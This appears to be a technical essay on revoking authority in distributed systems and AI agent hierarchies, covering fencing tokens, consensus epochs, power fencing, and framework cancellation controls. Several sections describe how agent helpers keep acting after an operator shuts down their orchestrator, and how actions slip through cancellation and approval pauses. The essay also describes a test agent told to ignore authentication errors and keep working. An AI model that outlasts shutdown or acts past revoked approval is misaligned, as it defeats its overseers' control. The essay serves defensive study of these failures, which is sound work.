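Nested end times don't help when someone stops the parent agent early. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that gives 50 helpers tokens valid for an hour. The agent starts producing insecure code and the operator shuts it down, but the helpers keep submitting and deploying changes until their tokens expire.

Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, proposes making each helper's credential depend on its parent. The parent produces a signed message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds, and a helper must attach a recent one to each request. The receiving service checks the signature against a stored key and the heartbeat's age against its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact anyone. When the parent stops, so do the heartbeats, and the helpers soon lose access. This is much like Gray and Cheriton's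 server leaving a file out of its broadcast, except that the receiving service enforces the limit.

With Deochake's recommended settings, the parent produces a heartbeat every ten seconds, and the service accepts each one during that ten-second period and the next three. If the parent stops just after producing a heartbeat at second 0, its helpers keep their access until second 40. If the clocks disagree by up to a second, the helpers can keep it until second 41.

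Deochake tested the idea in a sandbox with agents running on GPT-4o-mini. He killed the orchestrator of five workers while they were making continuous tool calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats on a shorter setting, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In another test, he told an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep working. It tried ten more calls after its access ended, and all ten failed. He also killed the top agent in a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, and the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds.

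The small, older model matters little here because the checks happen outside it. The baseline matters more, since the 90-fold improvement Deochake reports compares 40 seconds with an hour. Compared with the five-minute certificates he also considered, the improvement is 7.5-fold. He didn't test the system across real data centres in different regions.

Heartbeats also make the helpers depend on prompt delivery and accurate clocks. Even a healthy group of agents stops working after 40 seconds without a heartbeat. In a simulation that lost 10 percent of messages, however, services wrongly refused only 0.15 percent of requests. When Deochake set a service's clock 30 seconds slow, helpers kept their access for 70 seconds instead of 40.

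A heartbeat shows that the parent is running but doesn't show that its work is still authorized. If a manager withdraws approval for a deployment but nobody stops the parent agent, the heartbeats continue and so does the deployment. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can also produce heartbeats. The issuer must then tell every service to stop trusting the key, which brings back the original problem of getting a message through. And 48 calls may be enough to do serious damage before the credential expires.

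### Tokens and agents that nobody switches off

Many organisations set no end time. Pogorelec (2026), in *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, reported figures from the security vendor BlueFlag Security on tokens that give access to companies' code. Of these tokens, 99 percent had no expiry date, 84 percent allowed changes to the code, and 47 percent had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. The tokens belong to all kinds of software, not only AI agents. But in six out of ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository.

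Another vendor, Arrakis Security, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76 percent of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days, and 44 percent hadn't run for 180. Nineteen percent used keys and tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' own settings. Roughly a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started by a request from outside the company, and they had no way to verify who sent it.

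Both vendors sell security products, and their customers may not be typical. Some of the agents that looked dormant may run only once a quarter, although the 180-day figure is harder to explain by a quarterly schedule. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". Revocation depends on someone remembering that the agent exists, whereas a 90-day limit on its credentials would have ended its access automatically, provided no script was renewing them.

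## The case for refusal: epochs and fencing tokens

A lease couldn't stop node A because A froze after checking its lock. Another approach works without A's cooperation. Each time authority changes hands, the issuer raises a number called the epoch, and any machine that receives a request with an outdated epoch refuses it. A may keep acting as leader indefinitely, as long as its requests have no effect.

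### Terms in Raft

Raft, the consensus algorithm in GitHub's Orchestrator, applies this inside a group of machines. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) calls Raft's epochs "terms". A typical group has five servers and can keep working if two fail. Each server stores the highest term it has seen and includes it in its messages. The leader sends regular messages to the others. A server that receives none for a randomly chosen time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, starts an election.

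Suppose server 1 is the leader in term 4 when a partition cuts it and server 2 off from servers 3, 4 and 5.

1. Server 3 stops receiving messages from the leader. It raises its term to 5, votes for itself and asks the others for votes.
2. Servers 4 and 5 move to term 5 and vote for server 3, which now has three votes out of five and becomes leader. A server can vote only once per term, so no other candidate can win term 5.
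3. Server 1 still acts as leader for term 4. It accepts a command from a client and copies it to server 2. But a leader may confirm a command only after a majority has stored it, and server 1 can reach only two servers, including itself. The client gets no confirmation.
4. The network recovers, and server 1 sends the command to server 4. Server 4 refuses it, because term 4 is lower than term 5, and includes its own term in the reply.
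5. Server 1 adopts term 5 and becomes a follower. If its unconfirmed command conflicts with server 3's log, it deletes the command.

Two servers acted as leader between steps 2 and 4, but no confirmed data was lost. Unlike the PostgreSQL primary in Sivko's test, a replaced Raft leader can't keep confirming writes, because it needs other servers to store each write and a majority of them will refuse.

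The election must also preserve commands that the old leader confirmed just before it lost its position. Any majority that stored a command shares at least one server with any majority that elects a new leader. That server must have stored the command before it voted, because after voting it would have refused anything from the old term. It also refuses to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Ongaro and Ousterhout use this overlap to prove that every new leader starts with every committed command.

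### Old leaders can still answer reads

A leader can't complete a write without other servers, so they can refuse it. But the leader can answer a read from its own copy, so the other servers can't refuse the read. Between steps 2 and 4, a client that asks server 1 for an account balance could get a figure that server 3 has already changed.

Raft's original remedy was for the leader to exchange messages with a majority before answering each read. That is a lot of overhead for protection during occasional elections, but large operators can't ignore the risk. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) reports that MongoDB's public cloud service runs about 200,000 replica groups and that half of them hold an election each week. That comes to roughly ten elections a minute, about half of them unplanned.

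Many designers instead use a lease, which lets the leader answer reads alone until a set time. Davis and colleagues found that the original description of Raft leases was vague and that programmers often implemented them incorrectly. Bugs reported in HashiCorp's version in 2016 and another reported in etcd, a widely used data store, in 2024 could all produce outdated reads, and all were still open when the paper came out in December 2025.

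Their own design combines expiry with refusal. Each log entry carries a timestamp, and a leader may answer reads for a fixed time after its latest committed entry. A new leader can accept writes immediately, but it doesn't commit them until the old leader's last entry has passed that age. The old leader's answers therefore remain correct until its lease ends. The new leader can answer reads too, unless it can't yet tell whether the old leader committed a relevant change. In one test, 99 percent of reads on the new leader succeeded immediately. Compared with checking a majority before every read, the design raised write throughput from about 1,000 to 10,000 per second. Letting both leaders answer reads requires clocks with a known limit on their error.

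ZooKeeper, a service that programs use to coordinate with one another, allows outdated reads in exchange for speed. Each server answers reads from its own copy of the data without consulting the others. Apache ZooKeeper's *ZooKeeper Internals* advises clients that need a stronger guarantee to write before reading, because a write requires a majority of servers. A lighter command, "sync", usually works but can fail in the unlikely case that two servers both act as leader.

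### Epochs in Paxos, ZooKeeper and Kafka

Paxos is an older consensus algorithm, and engineers often call its epochs "ballots". A server trying to become leader picks a number and asks the others to promise to accept nothing lower. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) has different servers draw from separate sets of numbers, so no two use the same one. One server might use 1, 4 and 7, and another 2, 5 and 8. A server that has made its promise for ballot 8 refuses requests from ballot 7, even if the sender was once the rightful leader.

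In Lamport's example, two servers both act as leader and propose different commands as the group's 135th. The algorithm guarantees that the group chooses at most one of these commands. But refusal can also stop all progress. If two servers keep raising their proposal numbers, each can block the other before either finishes. The group needs timeouts or randomness to settle on one leader.

ZooKeeper gives every change a 64-bit number. The first half is the epoch and the second half is a counter. A new leader adds one to the highest epoch it has seen and resets the counter to zero. An old leader in epoch 7 could assign numbers to a million changes, and all of them would still rank below the first change in epoch 8.

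Kafka, which stores and delivers streams of messages, assigns an epoch number to its controller, the machine that manages the others. The other machines reject requests from a controller with an older epoch. Apache Kafka's *An old controller coming out of long GC could update its epoch* describes a bug that defeated this rule. While one controller was frozen by garbage collection, the group elected another. When the old controller resumed, it received notice of the new epoch and updated its own number to match, but continued acting as controller, so its requests passed the epoch check. A Raft leader also adopts a higher number when it receives one, but it gives up leadership in the same step.

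Kafka also gives epochs to producers, the programs that send it messages. Starting a new copy of a producer raises the epoch and shuts out the old copy. But a producer used to keep the same epoch from one transaction (a group of messages) to the next, so a message from a cancelled transaction could arrive late and join the one that followed. Apache Kafka's *KIP 890 Transactions Server Side Defense* fixed this by raising the epoch after every transaction, so the epoch now identifies the transaction as well as the producer.

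### Fencing tokens

Node A, in the two-node example, wrote to an outside store that took no part in any election. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes how to extend refusal to such a store. Each time the lock service grants the lock, it also hands out a number higher than any before. This number is the fencing token, and the holder attaches it to each request. The store keeps the highest token it has received and applies a short rule:

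```
if token < highest:
    refuse the request
else:
    highest = token
    carry out the request
```

The earlier timeline now ends differently. The lock service gives A the number 33 and B the number 34.

| Second | What happens | Highest token in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lock service grants A the lock with token 33. | 32 |
| 1 | A reads the file, sending token 33. | 33 |
| 2 | A checks its lock and then freezes. | 33 |
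| 10 | A's lock runs out. The service grants B the lock with token 34. | 33 |
| 12 | B reads the file and writes its new version, sending token 34. | 34 |
| 16 | A resumes and sends its write with token 33. The store refuses it. | 34 |

A still doesn't check the time, but it can learn from the error message that it has been replaced. The rule also handles the late message, which A sent at second 3 while it still held the lock. When that message reaches the store at second 17, the store refuses it because its token is too low, without using a clock.

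In the table, both nodes send their tokens with reads as well as writes, because checking tokens only on writes can lose an update. Suppose B reads the file at second 12 but doesn't write until second 14, and A wakes and writes at second 13. If only writes carry tokens, the store hasn't yet received 34, so it accepts A's write. B then overwrites it with a version based on the older file, and A's change is lost even though the store had confirmed it. If B's read had carried token 34, the store would have refused A's write. Kleppmann recommends sending a token with every access to the locked resource.

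The comparison also has to accept a token equal to the last one, or a holder could make only one request per lock. The example code in Third Bit's programming tutorial *Distributed Lock Manager* refuses any token that isn't higher than the last, so a holder that read the file with token 33 couldn't then write to it.

A fencing token lets the store determine the order of holders, but not whether a lock has expired. If A wakes at second 11, before B has contacted the store, the store accepts A's write even though A's lock has run out. This is harmless when B later reads the file and builds on A's version, but it matters when nobody succeeds the old holder. The manager in the release example withdrew an approval without giving it to another agent, so the deployment service would never have received a higher number unless someone had raised the number and sent it to the service.

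### Chubby's sequencers

Google had a version of this technique ten years before Kleppmann's post. Burrows described how a team could use Chubby to choose a leader that writes to an existing file server. This required adding two statements and one extra value to the system. The leader acquires the lock and, with each write, sends the number of times the lock has been acquired. The file server rejects the write if that number is lower than the current count. Burrows found this easier than making existing servers take part in a consensus algorithm.

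Chubby packaged the number in what Burrows called a "sequencer", a short string containing the lock's name, its number, and whether the holder has exclusive or shared access. A server can check a sequencer by comparing it with the most recent one it has received, as in Kleppmann's rule, or by keeping a session with Chubby and checking the lock's current state. A server with a session can find out that the lock has a new holder even if that holder hasn't contacted it yet, but it then depends on Chubby.

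Chubby left this check to the services that used it. Its locks were advisory, so holding one prevented others from acquiring the same lock but didn't stop them from accessing the file it protected. Enforcing the locks would have required Google to make larger changes to many other services. Burrows also acknowledged that important protocols change slowly. For servers that couldn't check sequencers, Chubby offered the lock delay described earlier.

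### A leader-election library without fencing

Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, includes a library that programs use to choose a leader. Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), the library's documentation, warns that the library does not guarantee that only one client acts as leader, a guarantee it calls fencing. The documentation for the April 2025 version, Kubernetes' *package leaderelection*, has the same warning.

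The library relies on a lease that the leader renews in a shared record. By default, the leader tries to renew it every two seconds and gives up if it can't do so for ten. The other candidates wait until the record has gone 15 seconds without changing before they try to take over. The five-second difference allows for one machine's clock running up to about 1.5 times as fast as another's. Even with this margin, if the leader freezes just after renewing and wakes 20 seconds later, another candidate may already have taken over, and the old leader keeps working until the library signals it to stop.

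An exchange on the Kubernetes forum, *Trying to understand Lease Lock*, shows how easily people can misread what the version check on a lease protects. A user established that two leaders could briefly exist at once and asked whether two candidates could both take the lease. Another participant explained that each update includes the version of the record it started from, so Kubernetes accepts only one of two competing updates. But this protects only the lease record. When the leader changes something else, such as a file or a customer's account, that request carries no fencing token unless the programmer adds one.

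A leader can also cause an overlap by giving up its lease too early. The library has an option to release the lease when a program shuts down, so a successor needn't wait. The documentation warns programmers to finish all work the lease protects before shutting down, or two processes may do the work at once.

### The Redlock dispute

Kleppmann wrote his post to criticise Redlock, an algorithm for obtaining locks from five separate Redis servers. A client asks each server for the lock and holds it if at least three agree. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and blogs as antirez (2016), replied the next day. Programmers still cite both posts, partly because each author was right about something the other had not addressed.

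Kleppmann began by asking what happens when a lock fails. Some locks only save effort. If two machines do the same job, the owner may pay a few extra cents or a user may get the same email twice. For these, he thought one Redis server was enough and Redlock's five were a waste. Other locks protect correctness, and their failure could corrupt a file or give a patient the wrong dose of a drug. He argued that Redlock wasn't safe enough for those, because it depended on accurate clocks and limited delays and had no way to produce fencing tokens.

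Redis used the computer's ordinary clock to decide when a lock expired, and that clock can jump. In Kleppmann's example, a client gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. Server 3's clock then jumps forward, so the lock expires early there. A second client, which can't reach servers 1 and 2, gets the lock from servers 3, 4 and 5, so both clients have a majority.

Sanfilippo answered that administrators shouldn't change clocks by hand and that time software can correct them gradually. Redlock requires the servers to measure a short interval at about the same speed, not to agree on the time of day, and he accepted an error of 10 percent over five seconds. He agreed that Redis should use a timer that only counts forward, and said he would add one within weeks.

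A forward-only timer removes the jump. Redlock, like other leases, would still depend on an assumption about clock speed, but ordinary computer clocks easily meet it. Kleppmann's objection holds in a narrower form, because a large enough clock error could make Redlock grant the same lock twice, whereas consensus algorithms such as Raft can remain correct when clocks fail.

Kleppmann gave a second example that doesn't depend on faulty clocks. All five servers grant a client the lock, but the client freezes before it reads their replies. The grants expire and another client gets the lock. The first client then resumes, reads the five replies granting it the lock, and starts work.

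Sanfilippo pointed out that Redlock already prevents this, and he was right about this example. The client checks the time before it requests the lock and again after it receives the replies. If too much time has passed, it discards the lock. The frozen client would do this on waking, however long the pause or network delay had been.

The check doesn't protect against a freeze that begins just after it. Sanfilippo acknowledged this and added that every lock with an expiry time has the same weakness. Kleppmann had also written that the unsafe code in his post would fail with any lock service. So they agreed that no lock service could solve this problem by itself, but disagreed about whether fencing tokens were a realistic solution.

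**Does a store that can check tokens need a lock?** Sanfilippo found it strange to assume that the store could sort out conflicts. He argued that people use locks because they have no other control over the resource. A store that can reliably refuse every older token must already process requests in a single consistent order, so a programmer could often use it to prevent conflicting writes without a strong lock.

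For a single file, this is largely correct. Suppose A and B both read version 7, and each asks the store to save its change only if the file is still at version 7. B writes first and creates version 8, so the store refuses A's write. The file is safe without a lock, and a lock would only save the two nodes from wasted work.

The argument is weaker for a leader that changes many records over several hours. Suppose A reads two records and freezes, and B replaces it as leader. B has changed the first record but hasn't reached the second when A wakes. The second record is still at the version A read, so a version check, which only detects changes to that record, accepts A's write. A store that checked fencing tokens across all its records would refuse the write, because it had already received B's higher token with the first change.

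The store also has to do less than Sanfilippo's description suggests, at least when it is one machine. Burrows needed a single "if" statement in an existing file server. Supporting tokens is harder when the store has several copies, because every copy that can accept a write has to take the newest token into account.

Fencing tokens may not need to increase. Redlock gives each lock a long random value. Sanfilippo proposed that a client could write this value to the resource before starting work, and later save its changes only if the value was still there. If client A writes its value and freezes, and client B then replaces it with its own, A's later attempt to save fails.

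This prevents a lost update, but random values have no order, so the store can't determine which client is newer. If A freezes before marking the file and wakes after B has marked it, A replaces B's mark with its own, and the store then accepts A and refuses B, the rightful holder. That may be tolerable if the job is a single write, but if B was halfway through a series of changes, the job could remain unfinished. If the marks were rising numbers, the store would refuse A's lower-numbered mark.

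Sanfilippo also suggested that a store able to order tokens could generate increasing numbers for Redlock. The client would have to check the elapsed time again after receiving its number. Otherwise A could obtain the lock, freeze until it expired, and then receive a higher number than B.

Sanfilippo's best point was that people often use locks for work outside a database. A program might hold a lock while it moves a physical object or calls another company's service, and neither will check a fencing token. Kleppmann advised using a consensus system such as ZooKeeper and enforcing fencing tokens on every access. If the resource can't enforce them, a clock jump on one server still won't make ZooKeeper give two clients the same lock, but a client that freezes after its last check can do the same damage as before when it resumes.

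Kleppmann added a note on 9 February saying that Sanfilippo had made some good points but that he stood by his conclusions. Kleppmann's recommendation is sounder when the resource can check tokens and its data must not be corrupted. When a lock only saves effort, both men would accept occasional failures, and the single Redis server Kleppmann suggests takes fewer resources to run than Redlock.

### What the protected resource has to do

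Fencing moves the burden from the holder to the resource, and it fails if the resource does its part badly.

The resource has to keep the highest number through crashes, restarts and clean-ups. Inside a Raft group, each server saves its term and its vote to disk before replying to anyone. According to lecture notes from MIT, a server without its saved term could follow a leader that the group had replaced, and one without its saved vote could vote twice and help elect two leaders in one term. The issuer needs a lasting record too, because if a lock service restarts its count at 1, a new holder's requests will look older than those the store has already accepted.

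Kafka's developers found that an old producer could return after a long quiet period. Their example is a program that copies messages, running as two instances. Instance A handles messages up to number 4. Instance B then starts, which shuts A out, and handles message 5. Both sit idle until Kafka deletes its record of their shared identity. When A wakes and tries to handle message 5, Kafka no longer has the epoch that would exclude it. If A could recover by registering again, message 5 would be processed twice, so the developers decided that the error A receives must force it to restart. They also described a related case in which deleting old messages could delete the stored state about a producer, and a producer that Kafka had shut out might then be able to write again. *KIP 360 Improve reliability of idempotent transactional producer* proposed keeping that state for longer.

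The resource also has to compare the token and carry out the write in one indivisible step. Otherwise the check-to-use gap reappears inside the store. The store could find that A's token, 33, is still the highest, pause, and then accept B's write with token 34 before finishing A's. In a database, a programmer can avoid this by putting the comparison in the update command, so that the command changes the row only if the stored token is 33 or lower.

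The check must cover every way the old holder can cause harm. Kafka's machines rejected requests from an old controller, but the controller also wrote directly to ZooKeeper, where Kafka kept its settings, and those writes were not checked. Apache Kafka's *consider fencing zookeeper updates with controller epoch zkVersion* describes the resulting failure. A user asked Kafka to delete a topic, a named stream of messages. Controller A deleted one of the topic's records. Controller B took over and read another record, which A then deleted. This left B with a mixture of old and new information, and Kafka could keep malfunctioning even after the controller changed again. The developers fixed the problem in version 2.1.0.

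AWS's DNS software had a similar weakness in October 2025. If each endpoint had stored its current plan's number and refused older plans, the slow Enactor's overwrite would have failed.

A new holder's token also reaches different resources at different times. If B has written to one store but not to another, the second store will still accept token 33. B can prevent this by sending its token to every store before it starts work, but then it can't start while any store is unreachable.

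A wrong number can lock out the rightful holder. Apache Kafka reported a bug during its move away from ZooKeeper, in which a version check blocked writes from a newly elected controller. The error message attributed the failure to changes made by another controller. Plain fencing tokens also offer no protection against a dishonest client. If a client sends the number 1,000 and the store accepts it, the store will refuse every genuine holder until the lock service issues numbers that high. Raft and Paxos also assume honesty, so they tolerate servers that crash or run slowly but not servers that send false messages.

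Refusal also works only if the resource can check fencing tokens and reject requests that carry old ones. An email provider doesn't check them before it delivers a message, and a motor doesn't check them before it turns. In those cases, the successor has to wait to start work until it has made sure that the old holder has stopped.

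## The case for stopping the old holder: power fencing and cancellation

A motor that can't check a fencing token is still safe if the old holder can no longer send it commands. Operators of server clusters do this by cutting the old machine's power and waiting for confirmation that it is off before starting its work elsewhere. AI agents have gentler controls, such as cancel commands and time limits, but tests published in July 2026 found that an agent's actions can still take effect after these controls report a stop.

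### Cutting the power

Pacemaker is a widely used program for managing server clusters. Its manual defines fencing as the ability to prevent a node from running services even when the node doesn't respond to commands. (This kind of fencing doesn't use fencing tokens.) The most common form is STONITH, the technique GitHub's file servers used. Another is "fabric fencing", which leaves the machine running but cuts its access to the network or a shared disk.

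Suppose nodes A, B and C form a cluster, and B and C lose contact with A while A is writing to a shared disk.

1. B and C confirm that they form a majority, which entitles them to fence A.
2. One of them orders A's power switch to turn A off.
3. The switch cuts the power and reports that A is off.
4. B takes over A's work.

No other cluster operation runs while fencing is in progress, according to the *Fencing Overview* from Red Hat, whose version of Linux supports Pacemaker clusters. The lock manager and the shared file system also suspend activity. This wait reduces availability, but B no longer needs to know whether A crashed, froze or lost its network connection, because A is now off. Pacemaker also fences nodes that respond normally but can't stop a program that has to move to another node.

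The report in step 3 has to be true. A server with two power supplies keeps running if only one loses power, so Pacemaker's manual describes a setup in which fencing succeeds only when both power units report the required status. The manual also reproduces a warning that a common fencing tool, which operates the management controllers built into servers, might report success before the machine is off. An orderly shutdown is risky too. Sivko's isolated database kept confirming writes for minutes while it waited for its clients to disconnect. Red Hat therefore tells administrators to set up fencing as an immediate power-off.

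A node generally shouldn't fence itself, because it can't report the result once it is off. As SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* explains, it would have to report success before shutting down, and that report would be false if the shutdown failed.

The fencing device also has to work when A has failed. Pacemaker's manual rules out devices that depend on the cluster's own network, a dependency that was the weakness in GitHub's 2012 outage. At least one device must have a power supply separate from A's, since B can't distinguish a power cut at A from a network failure. A device that logs in to A and sends it a shutdown command is suitable only for testing.

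Fencing stops A, but a write that A has already sent may still arrive after B has taken over. To guard against late messages, B must either wait for them to arrive, as with Chubby's lock delay, or use a resource that can refuse them.

### Watchdog timers

A machine can also stop itself even if its own software doesn't notice a problem. A watchdog is a hardware timer that restarts the machine unless a program keeps resetting it. SUSE's *Storage protection and SBD* describes a fencing system in which a small monitoring program on each node resets the watchdog and checks a shared disk for messages. To fence A, another node writes a restart order to A's slot on that disk.

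If A has only lost its network connection, the monitoring program reads the order and restarts the machine immediately. If A's whole operating system has frozen, the program can neither read the order nor reset the watchdog, so the hardware restarts the machine.

The other nodes wait until the restart must have happened, since they don't observe it. For a watchdog set to 30 seconds, they must wait at least 60 seconds under SUSE's formula after writing the order before treating it as delivered, and allow at least 72 seconds for the whole operation. This is much like a lease, except that hardware enforces the holder's deadline, so even a frozen machine can't overrun it.

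SUSE recommends a hardware timer for production. A software substitute needs at least one working processor, so it can't restart a machine whose processors are all stuck.

The system can also run without a shared disk. Each node then restarts itself when it is no longer part of a majority, and the others wait at least twice the watchdog's timeout before assuming it has restarted. SUSE warns against this in two-node clusters, because a split leaves neither node with a majority.

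### When fencing fails or both sides fire

Many servers have a built-in controller that can switch them off remotely, but it usually shares the server's power supply. If that supply fails, the server is off and harmless, but the controller can't respond, so the cluster can't confirm that the server is off. SUSE warns that the cluster will then keep trying to fence the server indefinitely while all other operations wait. Administrators can reduce this risk by listing a second method, such as separate power switches, for Pacemaker to try if the first fails. SUSE also supports a method called "meatware", in which a person confirms that the machine is down and then tells the cluster to treat it as dead.

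In a two-node cluster, each node may conclude that the other has failed and order it powered off. The faster node usually stays on, but Digimer (2014) warned in *Stonith & two nodes cluster* that both orders can succeed, leaving both machines off. Jankowski and Bobic (2010), in *Starter Cluster / GFS*, had each reported seeing this on servers with built-in controllers.

Bobic's fix was to make each node wait a different length of time before fencing the other, and Pacemaker now has settings for this. If B must wait 15 seconds before fencing A but A can fence B immediately, A normally survives. Administrators can also use random delays, although SUSE notes that a short maximum makes it more likely that both nodes will fence each other at the same time. Larger clusters don't need delays because only the majority side may fence.

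Restarting a fenced node can lead to a fencing loop. Alteeve's *Fence Loop* describes two nodes whose connection has failed. Node 1 fences node 2, which restarts, can't reach node 1 and fences it. Node 1 then restarts and fences node 2 again. Red Hat's *How can I avoid fencing loops with 2 node clusters* associates the loop in newer clusters with turning off a default setting that makes a restarting node wait until it has seen its partner before it joins the cluster.

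### Six agent frameworks

Programmers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and provides ways to pause or stop it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested those controls in six open-source frameworks. Khan started from four expectations:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its consequential actions takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
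- A run that resumes after a pause doesn't repeat an action.
- Once the caller learns that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, none of its actions takes effect.

The vendors don't formally promise all of this. Khan inferred it from the controls' names, the documentation and advice to programmers, and left the maintainers to decide which departures from it are bugs.

Each test program was a very small workflow in which ordinary functions, rather than a language model, made the agent's decisions, so the outcome depended only on the framework. A log entry stood for an outside action, such as sending an email. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test, and each result held in at least three separate environments.

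| Framework | Acted during an approval pause | Acted after cancellation | Acted after a reported timeout | Repeated an action on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Yes | No, but reported the timeout late | No result |

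For the five Python frameworks, the cancellation column covers tools that run on a separate thread. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, does not distinguish between tools that run on a separate thread and those that don't.

### Why work continues after a cancellation

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside others. The main thread of a Python agent framework typically switches between tasks when one has to wait, for example for a reply from a website. If the caller cancels a task written to run this way, Python interrupts it the next time it waits. Khan found that such tasks stopped cleanly in all three Python frameworks where he tested them.

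Many tools are ordinary functions that don't give up control while they wait. Running one on the main thread would freeze it, so the framework hands the tool to a worker thread and waits for the result. Cancelling the run ends the wait but leaves the worker thread running, so the worker may send an email seconds after the caller learns that the run was cancelled. A timeout can fail in the same way, since it is often a cancellation triggered by a clock.

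In JavaScript, even code without a worker thread can continue after it is cancelled, because the language can't interrupt an operation that has already started. LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation, and the action took effect afterwards.

Some designs avoid particular faults. OpenAI's framework won't let a programmer attach its built-in timeout to a tool that it couldn't interrupt. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late work had finished, so its report was accurate, but the caller had to wait past the deadline and the action still took effect. When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, as its documentation states, and so repeats any action the step took before the pause. The Microsoft, OpenAI and LlamaIndex frameworks record completed work and don't repeat it.

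Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs that survive crashes, and it didn't repeat completed work either. A job that regularly reported its progress to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, but one that sent no reports finished its work after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour.

### What an approval pause leaves running

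Suppose the release agent asks for approval to deploy version 7 and, in the same step, emails customers to announce it. The framework holds the deployment while the manager decides, but the email goes out, so customers read about version 7 even if the manager rejects the deployment. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action had this fault.

To find out when it occurs, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval step and one to three actions. LangGraph works in rounds, running all the steps that are ready before moving on to the next set.

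| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same round as the approval step | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval step on its own branch | 0 of 363 |

A faster manager couldn't have prevented the 577 actions, because LangGraph completes the round before anyone can answer. But in the last row, the approval step always held the actions that came after it, so a LangGraph programmer can avoid the fault by placing every action that needs approval after that step.

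The fault also requires an agent to make several requests at once, which models seldom did on ordinary work. Khan ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. The models requested a consequential action in 71 of the batches of calls, and never combined one with a simple lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches, and the Claude model never did. Both models are old, and newer ones may combine actions more often.

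Khan got much higher rates on three tasks chosen because models tended to combine requests on them. Across four models, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In these runs, the test program always put the approval step on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the figure measures how often the models combined requests. It doesn't show how often approvals fail in real products. Khan's search of public bug reports found two cases of work continuing after cancellation, but none in which a user described an action taking effect during an approval pause.

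### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that each tool must consult before it acts. The tool sends the name of the run, a fixed name for the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
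3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The worker thread that survives a cancellation keeps running, but the first rule blocks its request to send the email. SoundGate therefore works more like a store that checks fencing tokens than like a power switch. A tool that can't reach the gate must not act.

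In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every fault found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 runs took an action during the pause when routed through it. It also released all 20 legitimate changes the agent requested in 20 customer-service conversations with automatic approval, adding about a millisecond to each change.

These results hold only if every action goes through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. The code that connects a Python tool to the gate is 22 lines long, but a company has to find every tool that needs it, and one missed tool can act without permission. Khan's stronger option has the operating system block the tools' network connections to everything except the gate. A tool that someone forgot to connect then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. But the block also stops connected tools from reaching the email provider, so a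 real deployment would need another program, on the gate's side, to send the approved message.

SoundGate also has a check-to-use gap, because the tool acts after the gate releases the action. If a worker thread pauses after the release and resumes after the user has cancelled the run, it can still send the email. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't take back an action it has released. A program that both checked the permission and sent the email could make this gap much smaller.

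### What the confirmation describes

When a power switch reports that an outlet is off, every program and thread on the machine it powered has stopped, including any the operator didn't know about. A cancel command may confirm only that the framework received the request or stopped waiting for a result. In the frameworks Khan tested, the caller could receive that confirmation while a worker thread was still preparing to act.

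Server clusters don't always get direct evidence that the old machine has stopped, either. Some power tools report success too early, and the other nodes infer a watchdog's restart from the time that has passed. In both cases, though, the cluster's designers make the successor wait until they can assume the old machine has stopped.

The closest equivalent for an agent is to kill the operating-system process or virtual machine in which it runs and confirm that it has exited. This also ends the agent's worker threads, so it would have prevented the late email if the thread hadn't already sent it. It doesn't stop work on other machines, such as the work of helpers that outlive their orchestrator, as in Deochake's test. To stop all the helpers, an operator would first need to know where they were running.

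## The case for checking an agent's authority at the moment of action

If the services that make changes refuse every request without current authority, an agent's helpers can't put their work into effect, even when the operator can't find them all. In the release example, the deployment service would confirm that the manager's approval still stands as part of the same operation that installs version 7. This is the same kind of check that a store makes when it verifies fencing tokens.

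Many services already check requests at the moment of action. A web request can include an If-Match condition, so that the service makes a change only if the resource is still at the version the sender read. The release agent's request would pass this check, because the manager withdrew the approval without changing version 7 or the servers. A fencing token would not stop the request either, unless a successor had already used a newer token.

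*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a rule that works without a successor. Each request carries the epoch in which someone authorized it, and the component that lets actions through rejects the request unless that epoch is still current. If the manager's withdrawal raises the epoch from 4 to 5, the agent's request fails at 09:30 because it still carries 4. The agent can then ask for a new decision. The rule depends on the withdrawal reaching the record that the component checks for the current epoch.

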